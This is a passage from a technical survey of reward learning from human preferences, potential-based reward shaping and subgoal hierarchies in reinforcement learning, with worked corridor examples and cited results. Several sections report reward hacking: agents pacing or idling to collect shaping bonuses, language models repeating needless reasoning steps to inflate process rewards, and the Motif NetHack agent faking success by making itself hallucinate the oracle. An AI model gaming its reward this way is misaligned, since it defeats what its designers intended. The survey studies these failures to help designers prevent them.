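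In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer people toward one reading or the other, again with the delivery game. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training on such judgements.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
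| Display the figure for each segment | 39 to 43 | clear | clear |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | clear | clear |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | clear | none |
| Reword the question | 9 | small | not significant |

The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about "better immediate outcomes" for partial return or "better decision-making" for regret. Displaying the figures works only if the designer already knows the true reward, so it is a proof of concept. The researchers suspect that regret failed to carry over to the new game because calculating it had tired people. There was also less room for a shift, because untrained people were already closer to regret than the trained group was to partial return.

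Training people to answer more consistently did not always make their answers more useful. Participants who learned to calculate partial return followed it closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices were worse than those learned from an untrained group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problems described in the earlier proofs.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on the regret reading. It simulates human answers from the change in expected return, which equals negated regret when chance plays no part. It applies these answers to whole attempts instead of segments, and notes that this makes it harder to assign credit to single steps.

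### A learned advantage used as a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens when people answer by regret but the training program models their choices as based on partial return. Both formulas add up one number per transition and compare the totals, so the fitting procedure is the same for both. When the choices reflect regret, the fitted numbers approximate the optimal advantage, $A^*$, and the program mistakenly uses them as rewards.

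If the scores are exact, this mistake doesn't change which policies are best. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the highest possible total from any state is 0, and the agent achieves it by always taking the highest-scoring action. In the corridor, the first step left earns 0 and a step right earns −2, so even an agent with $\gamma = 0$, which maximizes only its next reward, goes left toward the key. The agent doesn't need to look ahead because the score already accounts for later consequences. Some designers set this up on purpose by training a short-sighted agent on a far-sighted overseer's approval.

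Learned scores contain errors, however, and comparing segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every score. Suppose every learned score in the corridor is 1.5 too high. Walking into the locked door has an advantage of −1, so it scores +0.5, and an agent that maximises its undiscounted total can increase that total without limit by walking into the door forever. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state still goes left for the key, because that scores +1.5.

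Knox and colleagues compared these two uses of the learned scores in 1,080 runs on small grids, and performance differed in only 75. In 73 of those, they could predict which use would do better from whether the total was positive or negative for the most rewarding loop, a segment that ends where it began. Adding zero-reward transitions from the finished state back to itself moved the scores closer to their proper level. The better remedy is to treat the scores as advantages and choose the highest-scoring action directly.

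The same reasoning offers a new interpretation of chatbot training. For ChatGPT and similar systems, people compared single replies, and developers trained the model to maximise each reply's score as if the conversation ended there. Ignoring the later turns is hard to justify if the scores are rewards. If they are advantages, the people comparing replies have already allowed for those turns, and the same code is correct. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this second interpretation in its training objective, on the grounds that people compare a reply with what the model could have written instead. The delivery study supports that idea for vans on a grid, but a rater who looks at one reply may find it much harder to foresee where a conversation will go.

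### What the judge has to know

A judge who knows the optimal value function $V^*$ and can see the full state can judge any single transition without error. But knowing $V^*$ amounts to having solved the task. A program can estimate values by running an agent from the same state many times, whereas a person watching a clip has to guess them.

A judge who scores steps by regret but wrongly believes that the corridor's door is open makes the same mistake as a judge who scores them by distance to the goal. If the door were open, the value of each cell would be minus its distance to the goal, so the first judge assigns a regret of 0 to the step right and 2 to the step left, and prefers the step right. The verdict alone therefore cannot show whether the mistake came from a false belief about the door or from a short-sighted standard.

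A person's false belief can also distort the goal a program infers from their choices. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach a treasure quickly on a grid where moving left leads to a dead end. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers that it go left. A program that uses the real layout and assumes this choice reflects advantage infers that the person wants something at the left edge.

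Marklund and Van Roy propose to score a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is its partial return plus $V(s_T)$, the judge's own estimate of what will follow the last state. The program learns the reward and the estimate separately, so the judge's mistakes can go into $V$ instead of the reward. They prove that the learned reward then expresses the judge's real goals, provided that some reward function can express those goals and that the judge prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two artificial judges had the same goal, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. The program recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer when both segments ended in the same state, since the estimates then cancel.

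This method recovers the goal without correcting the verdict. An agent that knows the corridor can use the recovered reward to plan its own way to the key, but a system that uses the verdicts directly to choose steps or filter data still moves right. Marklund and Van Roy also find that none of the three formulas reliably recovers the goal when the judge goes by advantage and holds false beliefs.

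Some judges may not apply any stable standard. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined scores that 50 people gave in real time while agents played bowling, searched for treasure and played hide-and-seek. Similar or nearly identical stretches of behaviour within the same attempt received very different scores, and most evaluators' scores were not clearly aligned with the behaviour. Even if the average judge has a fair sense of value, a single verdict on a step may be mostly noise.

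### Who takes the next step

$A^*$ assumes that the agent will act perfectly from the next step onward, which an agent in training rarely does. Suppose that attempts in the corridor end after 20 steps, and that the agent always fetches the key but opens the lock only with probability $p$. If it fails, it stands at the door until time runs out. Starting left then has an expected return of $-20 + 8p$, and starting right before going back for the key has an expected return of $-20 + 6p$. Starting left, the correct move, is therefore better by $2p$, which is 2 for an agent that always opens the lock, 0.2 for one that succeeds one time in ten, and 0 for one that always fails.

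A judge who scores steps by the agent's present ability would give almost no credit for fetching the key until the agent can open the door. But the agent has to fetch the key before it can practise using it.

People seem to adjust their verdicts to the learner's past behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. During the first two rounds, the dog either crossed the area, avoided it by a roundabout route, or took the best permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route, and the participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had crossed the area before and was now improving, −18.3 if it had already been taking the roundabout route and had not improved,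 and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route and was now doing worse.

MacGlashan and colleagues interpret such feedback as $A^\pi$, the advantage over the agent's current policy. This explains the praise, which $A^*$ can't explain because it is never positive. $A^\pi$ doesn't fully explain the −18.3, since an action the dog always takes has an advantage of 0 over its own policy. Those participants were probably also comparing the dog with a better one.

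Their algorithm, COACH, uses the trainer's feedback in place of a computed estimate of the advantage. They used it to teach a small robot five behaviours. An earlier method, TAMER, treats feedback as a fixed score for an action and picks the action with the highest predicted score. TAMER can unlearn a behaviour after the agent has mastered it, because people then praise it less. COACH avoids this because zero advantage means "as good as usual". However, the trainer has to infer the agent's policy from its behaviour. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, that COACH can settle on poor behaviour even when the feedback is an advantage. They proved that a variant that learns from complete episodes does converge.

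A judge of a short segment has to assume something about how the agent will act afterward. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a judge who assumes perfect driving will recommend it even to a car that may fall off. Dandekar and colleagues argue that the judge should assume the best policy that training on the available comparisons could produce. By this standard, fetching the key deserves credit if the agent will be able to use it by the end of training. No judge can know that policy in advance, and they offer it as a reference point, not as something to calculate.

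They tested the idea on a small grid with cliffs, using simulated judges and agents that made a fixed share of their moves at random. The table gives the average return after training:

| Share of random moves | Judge assumes a perfect agent | Judge assumes the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

When the judge knew the true share of random moves, the agents that made the most random moves did slightly better, but the agent that made 10 percent of its moves at random did worse. Wrongly assuming that a perfect agent made between 10 and 50 percent of its moves at random did far more harm, reducing its return from 7.92 to between 1.71 and 3.49. Judging by $A^*$ was therefore a fairly safe default on this grid.

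Human judges' beliefs about the agent also vary. Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving well and another group a video of one crashing. Both groups then compared the same kinds of legal driving, with 46 people per group in the analysis. The group that saw the crash chose the cautious option more often (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The researchers recommend showing judges typical, unselected runs of the current agent before they start.

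Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a judge may not know the best policy. In their model, the judge adds the reward within the segment to the return expected if the agent carries on as before. For example, they say, an evaluator would prefer an agent moving closer to its goal to one moving away. In the corridor, that preference is the original mistake, so extrapolating from the agent's behavior helps only if the judge can tell that the agent is heading for the key.

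Their model weights an error in the judge's forecast by $\gamma^{L-1}$ for a segment of $L$ steps, so verdicts on longer segments depend less on the forecast. But their training method multiplies together one probability ratio for every step, and those products become more erratic as segments grow. In their experiments, policies were worse when segments were too short or too long.

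## What happens when step verdicts become rewards

If a judge's low score for the first step toward the key becomes part of the agent's reward, training is likely to discourage that step, but this depends on how the designer turns scores into rewards.

### A penalty that the agent earns back

Suppose that at each step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus the change in the judge's score:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

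Researchers call this potential-based shaping, and they call the score $\Phi$ a potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it leaves the set of best policies unchanged, however bad the score is. The sum of the added rewards over an attempt of $T$ steps shows why:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

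The agent gains the score of each state when it arrives and gives back the same amount when it leaves, so every score between the first and the last cancels. The agent can't choose its first state, so the first score is the same for every policy. If the last score is also the same for every policy, shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return and cannot change how the policies rank.

In the corridor, with $\gamma = 1$, the score is minus the distance to the goal. It starts at −4 and ends at 0, so every successful route collects +4:

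| Route | Step penalties | Changes in score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key first | −12 | −4 + 8 = +4 | −8 |
| Door first, then key | −16 | +2 − 6 + 8 = +4 | −12 |

The agent loses four points on the way to the key and regains them on the way back, so the better route still scores four points higher.

The same cancellation works for single actions. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, starts from the equation that defines the best achievable return and subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides:

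$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the same equation for the shaped task, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, the advantages don't change. At the start of the corridor, a step left now earns −2 and leads to a state worth −6, for a total of −8. A step right earns 0 and leads to a state worth −10. Stepping right earns two points more immediately but leads to a state worth four points less, so its advantage is still −2. The identity also holds for policies other than the best one, so shaping doesn't change how far their returns fall short of the best.

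The theorem requires the potential to be a fixed function of the state and the formula to use the agent's own discount. In a task that never ends, $\gamma$ must be below 1 and the scores bounded, so that the last term goes to zero. In a task that ends, all final states need the same potential, usually 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the proof also assumes that every policy eventually finishes. The corridor violates this assumption, since an agent can walk into the locked door forever. The violation does no harm there because shaping gives that agent only two points, while its step penalties grow without limit.

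Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other reward added to transitions is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that other forms can still be safe in a particular task or under extra assumptions, because the converse only rules out a guarantee that ignores how the environment works.

### Earning a reward for waiting at the door

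With a discount of 0.9, shaping appears to reward the wrong behaviour. An agent that walks into the locked door stays in cell 6, where the score is −2, and receives $0.9 \times (-2) - (-2) = 0.2$. If it leaves to get the key instead, its first step earns −0.7.

An agent that waits forever gets 0.2 at every step, but later rewards count for less, so its shaping rewards total $0.2 / (1 - 0.9) = 2$. An agent that leaves the door, fetches the key and reaches the goal also gets exactly 2 from shaping, because its larger gains come later. The difference between the two therefore comes from the ordinary penalties, which add up to −10 for waiting forever and about −7.7 for the fourteen steps to the key and the goal. With shaping, the totals are −8 and −5.7, so fetching the key is still better by 2.3.

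*Reward Machines* (2020) contains a similar case. With the same discount, an agent that has to get a coffee receives an extra 0.09 for each step in which it makes no progress before it has the coffee, and 0.1 for each such step afterwards. It also receives an extra 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, which ends the attempt in failure. These extra rewards don't change which policy is best, although they look perverse.

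### What a bad score still costs

The theorem compares policies but doesn't address how long an agent takes to find a good one. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent learning from shaped rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates of $Q(s,a)$ equal the score $\Phi(s)$. For many ways of choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically. The proof covers agents that store a separate number for each state and action, not neural networks.

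In the corridor, shaping by distance is like initially estimating each cell's value as minus its distance to the goal. These estimates would be correct if the door were open. For the agent without a key, the true value of cell 6 is −14, but the initial estimate is −2. The agent has to lower this estimate, and those of the cells behind it, before the walk to the key looks worthwhile. Until then, it tends to return to the door. If training stops too early, it may still be standing there, even though the rewards don't make that the best policy.

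A good score speeds up learning. If the potential were $V^*$, the shaped reward would equal the advantage, so the agent would not need to look ahead. The judge's quality therefore affects how fast the agent learns, which can still determine whether it learns anything within a limited budget.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) measured this effect with simulated robot arms. Their judge compares pairs of camera images, and a neural network turns the comparisons into a potential. For one experiment, they replaced the judge with a program that knew the true distances and gave wrong answers at a fixed rate. They trained 20 agents at each rate to open a door. The agents learned faster when at least 60 percent of the answers were correct. When every answer was wrong, the agents at first did worse than agents trained without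 shaping, but they still learned the task and eventually overtook them. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading score may make an agent explore more efficiently. That is plausible for an arm that must find the right contact by chance, but an agent in a corridor with a dead end has less to gain from exploring.

In theory, adding a constant to the potential shouldn't affect which policy is best, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which it measurably improved learning with neural networks.

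### Uses that break the guarantee

Later rewards offset the penalty for the detour only if the agent maximises the total reward over the whole attempt and that total includes every rise and fall in the evaluator's score.

An agent that picks the best-scored action at each step never gets that far. From cell 4, a step right scores +1 and a step left scores −1, so it goes right. At the door, walking into it scores 0 and stepping back scores −1, so the agent stays there. An agent trained with $\gamma = 0$ on these scores does the same. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the agent's own discount in the shaping term. With $\gamma = 0$, that term is $-\Phi(s)$, which is the same for left and right and so favors neither.

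Optimising over too few steps has a similar effect. If attempts end after $n$ steps, any that haven't reached the goal have the total $-n + \Phi(s_n) + 4$, so their totals differ only through the final cell. Fetching the key therefore beats going to the door only if attempts last at least 11 steps, the same threshold as for the judge's window. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) traces this bias to the leftover term $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$, where $H$ is the length of the attempt.

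The standard fix is to set the final potential to zero wherever an attempt stops. In the corridor, every unfinished attempt of the same length then has the same total. This removes the reason to prefer the door, but also any overall reward for partial progress. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps the final potential, giving up the strict guarantee to try to speed up learning. *ProCredit* (2026), a method for language agents, also keeps it, but adds an outcome reward so that any success scores higher than any failure. The best policies therefore stay the same as long as the task is solvable, and progress only affects how attempts with the same outcome rank. An attempt cut off after 9 steps in the corridor cannot succeed, so the outcome reward couldn't correct the preference for the door.

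A designer may also reward rises and ignore falls, perhaps to avoid punishing exploration. A step left and a step back right then earn +1 together. If each step carries a penalty of $c$, this round trip nets $1 - 2c$, which is positive whenever $c$ is less than one half. At a penalty of 0.4, each round trip nets 0.2, so an agent without a time limit does best by pacing forever, and one with a limit has a reason to delay finishing. At the corridor's usual penalty of 1, pacing loses points and fetching the key first remains the best route, although its lead over going to the door first shrinks from four points to two.

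In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem while training a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The case helped motivate the theorem.

A gentler version gives a reward only when the agent beats its best score so far. Every successful route in the corridor then earns +4, the walk to the key is not penalized, and pacing earns nothing. The reward is the change in a history-dependent potential, the agent's best score to date. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a related rule. It compares failed attempts with a successful one and gives credit only for matches further along than any already credited. Without that rule, agents could collect rewards for revisiting similar situations,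 and success fell by 3.6 percentage points to 90.1 percent.

Giving a bonus only once prevents such loops but can still change the best policy, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out. In the corridor, a single bonus of 6 for discovering that the door is locked would make it worth going to the door first. That route takes 17 steps, including the failed attempt to pass, and totals −11 with the bonus, compared with −12 for the direct route. Bonuses for subgoals can change the best policy in the same way.

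Adding up the scores themselves, instead of their changes, does more damage. The following totals include the step penalty, and attempts end after 20 steps:

| Added reward | Key first | Door first, then key | Stay at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12 | −16 | −20 |
| Changes in score | −8 | −12 | −18 |
| Rises only | −4 | −6 | −18 |
| Scores themselves | −66 | −82 | −61 |

When the scores themselves are the rewards, each step far from the goal carries a large penalty. The detour passes through the most distant cells, so the agent does better by staying at the door. Making the scores positive creates another problem. Adding 8 to every score doesn't affect the changes from step to step, but the agent now gains 6 and loses only 1 for each step at the door. Without a time limit, it has no reason to finish.

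When Müller and Kudenko used the same kind of judge's score directly as a reward alongside the task reward, it interfered with learning in three of the five tasks in their main comparison. Agents rewarded for changes in the score learned faster than unshaped agents in all five. The same problem occurs in models that write out their reasoning. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a language model could collect a very high total reward by repeating unnecessary steps, and proposed rewarding the difference between neighbouring scores to keep the total bounded. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), rewards rose quickly while the text grew repetitive and accuracy fell. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to produce more "thinking" steps, which scored well, and fewer steps that worked toward a solution.

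Finally, a designer may use the scores to discard data. Every successful attempt in the corridor contains at least four steps that lower the score, so a filter that rejects attempts with such steps rejects every success. If the filter removes only those steps, the remaining data shows agents walking right, with and without the key, but never going to fetch it. A model that imitates this data goes to the door without the key. Imitation doesn't maximise total reward, so no later reward corrects the error.

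*ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter of this kind for robots. It cuts recorded attempts into short runs of actions, estimates the change in progress over each, and in the simplest version trains only on runs with a positive change. On long simulated tasks, filtering raised success by 13.7 percentage points over imitating everything. Nearly half of the 4,096 recorded attempts had failed, so there were many mistakes to remove. The judge also looks at the whole recording and scores events, so it could count picking up a tool as progress. A filter that measured distance instead would drop the opening of the best route in the corridor unless each run covered at least 9 steps.

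### Net progress on a task graph

In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) directly tested the difference between changes and sums. Their agents use tools to work through a series of images and must save what they will need later. In one task, the agent reads text in successive images and then has to say which image contained a particular word.

The method represents each task as a graph of subgoals, with arrows from prerequisites to the steps that depend on them. A program verifies a subgoal only if the agent has the required evidence and has met all the prerequisites. The potential is roughly the share of subgoals verified, plus partial credit for retrieving saved records. Each action earns

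$$r_t = \tilde\Phi_t - \tilde\Phi_{t-1} - \frac{e_t}{|V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of subgoals and $e_t$ is 1 if the action was an error. Saving a useful record earns credit once, and keeping it earns nothing more. If the agent corrupts a record that supports three other verified subgoals, it loses credit for all four.

Their main proposition has three parts. First, the potential reaches 1 exactly when the agent has completed the whole task. Second, losing a verified subgoal and regaining it earns no net progress, and the agent still loses points for any errors along the way. Third, the partial credit for retrieval is limited, so an incomplete attempt always ends below 1. The proof assumes that every subgoal has a positive weight, nothing counts as verified at the start, all paths through the graph lead to the final answer, and each arrow corresponds to evidence the program can check.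 Another theorem shows that a reward based on the scores before and after a step adds up to zero around every loop only if it is a difference of potentials, possibly after rescaling the score.

Chen, Qin and colleagues also show how summing scores can favour an agent that fails. One agent completes everything except the answer in its first step and then does nothing. Another makes steady progress and finishes at the last step. If the answer is a tenth of the task and attempts last 20 steps, the first agent collects 18 points and the second 10.5. Rewarding the change in score at each step instead gives them 0.9 and 1.

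They then trained copies of a small vision-language model with different rewards and the same budget. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each version completed with all the required evidence:

| Progress reward | Main test, 500 tasks | New tasks, 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in score | 25.8 | 15.5 |
| None | 23.8 | 12.5 |
| Sum of scores | 22.6 | 12.0 |

On the main test, rewarding changes in scores did 3.2 points better than rewarding their sum, with a 95 percent interval of 1.0 to 5.6. Rewarding the sum did slightly worse than giving no progress reward. Rewarding changes beat no progress reward by only 2 points, or ten tasks out of 500, and the model without a progress reward verified a larger average share of subgoals on that test, 54.1 percent against 51.8. With a larger model, the complete method finished 60.0 percent of a separate set of 200 tasks, compared with 48.5 percent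 for training on final answers. Part of that gain came from updating individual actions instead of whole attempts.

The training rule gives each action a weight with the same sign as its immediate reward, so an action that lowers the potential becomes less likely even if a later gain would make up for it. If the potential were distance in the corridor, the rule would discourage every step toward the key. The rewards would still cancel correctly over the whole attempt, but the update doesn't use their total. With a graph of subgoals, walking to the key usually doesn't change the potential, so it receives a weight of zero. Agents in these tasks mostly accumulate evidence and have little reason to give it up, so the results don't test whether the method can learn a necessary detour.

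Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar graph but usually limit the reward for any one step to between −0.3 and +0.3. This limit can let an agent gain reward by losing progress and then recovering it. If the score falls by 0.6 in one step, the agent loses only 0.3, and if it then recovers in two steps of 0.3, it gains 0.6, for a net gain of 0.3. Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the best policy stays the same. Their method still raised success by up to 10 points over a comparable method on household tasks, so a reward can help in practice without that guarantee.

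### Judges whose scores depend on history

The theorem's potential is a fixed function of the state, but a learned judge may score a whole transcript or video, so its score for the same situation may depend on what came before. Its scores may also change as developers retrain it. This is a serious objection to applying the theorem to such judges, but the cancellation only requires that the score added when the agent enters a state be the same one subtracted when it leaves.

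*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a potential can depend on the entire history of states. Each score then belongs to a history instead of a state, and is still added once and subtracted once. However, an agent that sees only the present state may find such rewards hard to predict, even if they cancel over the attempt.

A judge that compares "before" and "after" afresh at every step is more dangerous, because its rewards may not cancel out when the agent returns to where it started. One of the models Müller and Kudenko used chose the second of two images in at least 80 percent of its answers. If a designer always showed the later image second and used the answers as rewards, the agent could earn a bonus for almost any step. In the corridor, a bonus of more than 1 per step would outweigh the step penalty, and the agent would gain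 by never finishing. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by comparing randomly chosen images and fitting one score to each image, so the same score applies when the agent reaches the pictured state and when it leaves.

Cancellation also limits the effect of errors that remain in the scores. Chen, Qin and colleagues show that if each score is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the sum of the changes over a recorded attempt is wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$, however long the attempt. Adding up $T$ scores directly can instead give an error of $T\varepsilon$. The rewards for individual steps can still be misleading, which matters when the training rule uses them one at a time.

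Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved a version of the theorem in 2012 for a potential that changes during training. When the agent arrives in a state, it must receive the score that the current version of the potential assigns, and when it leaves, it must give back that same score, even if the potential has since changed. This becomes difficult when an agent learns from stored experience. Bahrpeyma explains that updating only the arrival score in an old transition stops the scores from cancelling. Updating both scores makes them cancel again for the current version, but each new version gives the agent a slightly different learning problem. If the potential depends on the agent's own estimates or memory, the result applies to a larger problem that includes them and doesn't establish that the best policy in the original task is unchanged.

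Other extensions try to let designers add any reward without changing the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method that converted any reward into a potential over states, actions and time. Later work showed that this conversion could still change the best policy, and proposed reducing the added reward to zero by the end of training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends shaping to rewards that depend on a complicated history, in attempts of limited length. A generalisation of this method lets a designer reward any step as long as later corrections take back the full amount, adjusted for discounting, before the attempt ends. The correction at each step may depend only on rewards the agent has already received.

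*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* instead adjusts the added reward whenever, by the agent's own value estimates, it would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one. According to Bahrpeyma, this preserved the benefit of exploration bonuses in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where earlier corrections did no better than training without a bonus. The guarantee that optimality is preserved assumes that training settles on a stable policy. In practice, the correction also relies on the agent's value estimates, and in the corridor, an agent that has never opened the door has no estimate yet of what the key is worth.

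## Judging by subgoals

A designer who knows that the agent needs the key can tell it to fetch the key first. A judge can then measure progress toward the key until the agent has it, and toward the goal after that.

The progress score is $-d(s, g)$, where $g$ is the current subgoal and $d(s, g)$ is the number of steps from state $s$ to $g$. On the best route, four steps left reduce the distance to the key from 4 to 0, then eight steps right reduce the distance to the goal from 8 to 0, so all twelve steps count as advances. The judge needs only the active subgoal and a single transition to identify an advance, however long the corridor is.

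The method works because the score now ranks moves within a stage in the same order as $V^*$. Without the key, cell $c$ has value $-(c + 8)$ and subgoal score $-c$. The two differ by 8 in every cell, so they rank left and right the same way.

When the agent picks up the key, it goes from being one step from its current subgoal to eight steps from the next one, so a reward equal to the change in score would penalize it 7 points. The designer can avoid this by scoring each step against the subgoal that was active when the agent took it, or by adding a bonus of more than 7 points to the score once the agent has the key. With a bonus of exactly 8, the score equals $V^* + 8$ in every state. Setting the bonus exactly requires knowing the rest of the task, because 8 is the length of the remaining stage.

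### Options and subtasks

Hierarchical reinforcement learning builds such stages into the agent. Its standard building block is the option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define an option as a triple:

$$o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of states in which the option can start, $\pi$ is the policy that picks actions while it runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it stops in state $s$. The option "fetch the key" can start in any cell if the agent has no key. Its policy moves left, and it stops with probability 1 once the agent has the key. Korf's macros are simple options whose policy is a fixed sequence of moves.

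A higher-level policy chooses between options and receives the total reward collected during each one. In the corridor, it makes two decisions instead of twelve and receives rewards of −4 and −8. Inside an option, the agent can learn from a separate reward for reaching the subgoal, which researchers call a pseudo-reward or subgoal reward.

Doing well on each subgoal doesn't guarantee a good route overall. Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* defines two kinds of optimality for MAXQ, a method in which a programmer divides a task into a hierarchy of subtasks. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of all policies that fit the hierarchy. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

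In Dietterich's example, a robot in a room with two doors has to reach a goal in the next room and loses 1 point per move. The programmer defines two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the goal". The goal is 2 steps from just outside the upper door and 6 steps from just outside the lower one. Suppose the robot starts 3 steps from the upper exit and 1 step from the lower. The recursively optimal policy takes the lower door and needs 7 steps, while the hierarchically optimal policy takes the upper door and needs 5. A judge that measures distance to the nearest exit would approve every step of the longer route.

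The programmer can repair this by giving the robot −2 for leaving by the upper door and −6 for leaving by the lower one. These numbers are the values of the two exits, so they account for the rest of the journey. They are easy to find on a small map but not in general. Dietterich describes a 1995 algorithm by Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin that starts with guesses and corrects them after solving the whole hierarchy. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the problem repeatedly, which may take as long as solving it without subtasks.

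Dietterich nevertheless chose recursive optimality as the target for MAXQ, because a subtask that ignores its context is easier to reuse. A robot can use the same skill for leaving the room whether it is going to the kitchen or the garden. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that where this generality does harm, a designer can give up some of it by including the destination in the information the subtask uses.

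### When the decomposition is wrong

The two-door robot has sensible subgoals and pursues one of them too narrowly. In other cases the list itself is wrong. Suppose a designer in the corridor writes "reach the door, fetch the key, reach the goal". The agent walks two steps right, six left and eight right:

| Subgoals, in order | Steps taken | Steps scored as progress |
|---|---|---|
| Key, goal | 12 | 12 |
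| Door, key, goal | 16 | 16 |
| Door, goal | never finishes | 2 |

With the second list, all 16 steps count as progress, including the two with an advantage of −2, so you can't see the mistake from the verdicts on individual steps. Adding up the verdicts makes matters worse, because the longer route gets 16 points of progress and the better one gets 12. You can see the mistake with the ordinary step penalties, which give the longer route a return of −16 and the better one −12.

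The agent may also be able to correct the order. If the higher-level policy can choose freely among "reach the door", "fetch the key" and "reach the goal", it can learn from the total reward to skip the first visit to the door. If it must follow the list as written, 16 steps is the best it can do. Its policy is then both recursively and hierarchically optimal, so a policy can meet both of Dietterich's standards despite an error that the hierarchy itself imposes.

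A badly chosen stopping condition can keep a robot from ever reaching its goal, which is worse than sending it on an extra errand. Suppose the robot in Dietterich's two rooms can also move west, and the programmer ends the second room's subtask when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves that room. From most cells in the second room, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it. The first subtask then sends the robot out of the first room again, and it loops forever, completing one subtask after another. Dietterich fixes this by counting only the goal as success, but warns that such errors can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

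If the agent keeps its basic actions alongside the options, it can still find the best policy, although the extra choices may slow learning. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues add that finding a useful hierarchy can take more experience than solving a single task directly. The extra experience is easier to justify if the agent can reuse the hierarchy on many tasks, or if the designer can get the hierarchy from existing knowledge.

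### Language models as subgoal judges

Language models offered a convenient source of such knowledge, since their training text often says that keys open doors. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) was an early system that used a language model, Llama 2, to judge events in NetHack, a video game about exploring a dungeon. It collected the model's preferences between pairs of short messages from the game, fitted a reward function to them, and trained an agent on that reward. The agent achieved a higher game score than one trained directly on the score.

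One message that Motif rated highly was "The door opens." An open door has no value by itself, so the reward reflects what the player may find behind it. To stop the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, the researchers reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same attempt.

In one task, an agent trained on this reward combined with the task's own reward had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. It succeeded about 30 percent of the time but almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a particular monster and eat its corpse, which made it hallucinate. Another monster could then look like the oracle, and the game would record a success. An agent trained on the task reward alone didn't discover this trick. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues also found that rewording the language model's instructions, with almost the same meaning,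 led the agent to search for the real oracle instead.

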